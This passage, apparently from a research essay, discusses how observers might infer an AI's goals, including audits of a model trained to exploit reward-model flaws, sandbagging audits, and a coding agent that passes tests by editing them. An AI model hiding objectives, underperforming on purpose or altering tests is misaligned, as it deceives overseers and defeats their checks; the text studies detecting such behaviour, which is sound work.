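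The candidate principles are free text, with a few restrictions that resemble a grammar's. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a prompt limits each principle to 20 words and requires it to begin "Select the response that". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁶⁴ ways to fill the remaining 16 words, so nobody can list them all, and the observer depends on what the language model proposes. Another prompt gives the model some comparisons that a principle gets wrong and some that it gets right, and asks for exceptions or conditions. This can fix a principle that is too broad, but it can also add exceptions that fit only those examples.

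The annotating language model determines which response satisfies a principle such as "select the response that is more honest", so the principle's meaning may change when somebody replaces that model.

### Models with planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by training a known objective into a model and checking whether auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, taught a language model about flaws in reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. They examined its behaviour, its internal representations and its training data, and formed their hypotheses in ordinary language. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the same kind of exercise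 to models that deliberately perform below their ability.

This objective would be hard to express in a grammar. If an author wrote an atom for each known flaw in the reward model, a search might find a dozen separate habits but miss the single goal behind them, which is to do whatever the reward model scores highly. Expressing that goal takes an atom for what the reward model scores highly, or more exactly, for what the language model believes it scores highly. An auditor who knows only the habits can't predict what the language model will do when it learns of a new flaw.

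### Atoms for text and tools

A model's tool calls are the easier part of a vocabulary, because the software records each one. For a programming agent, p could mean "the tests pass" and m "the agent has just changed a test". The goal F p is then to get the tests to pass, and F p ∧ G ¬m is to do so without ever changing a test. They differ in the same way as "deliver the coffee" and "deliver the coffee without breaking anything". An agent that fixes the program without changing a test satisfies both. To tell which goal an agent has, an observer needs a task in which rewriting the test is easier than fixing the program, just as the coin game needed the platform.

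For text, a judge must decide whether an atom such as "the reply insults the user" is true. A language model can do this, and the principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* could supply some of the atoms. The model's mistakes would act like sensor errors. Some important atoms depend on facts that aren't in the text. For example, a statement is a lie only if the model believed it was false, and a transcript may show only that it was false.

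An observer would also have to work out how probable each recorded action is under each goal. Yuasa and colleagues trained new networks for every formula they tested, which would take a great deal of compute for a large language model. It would take less compute to instruct a copy of the model to pursue each candidate goal and see how probable the recorded actions become. But a model instructed to pursue a goal may behave differently from one that acquired the same goal in training, and nobody seems to have measured the difference.
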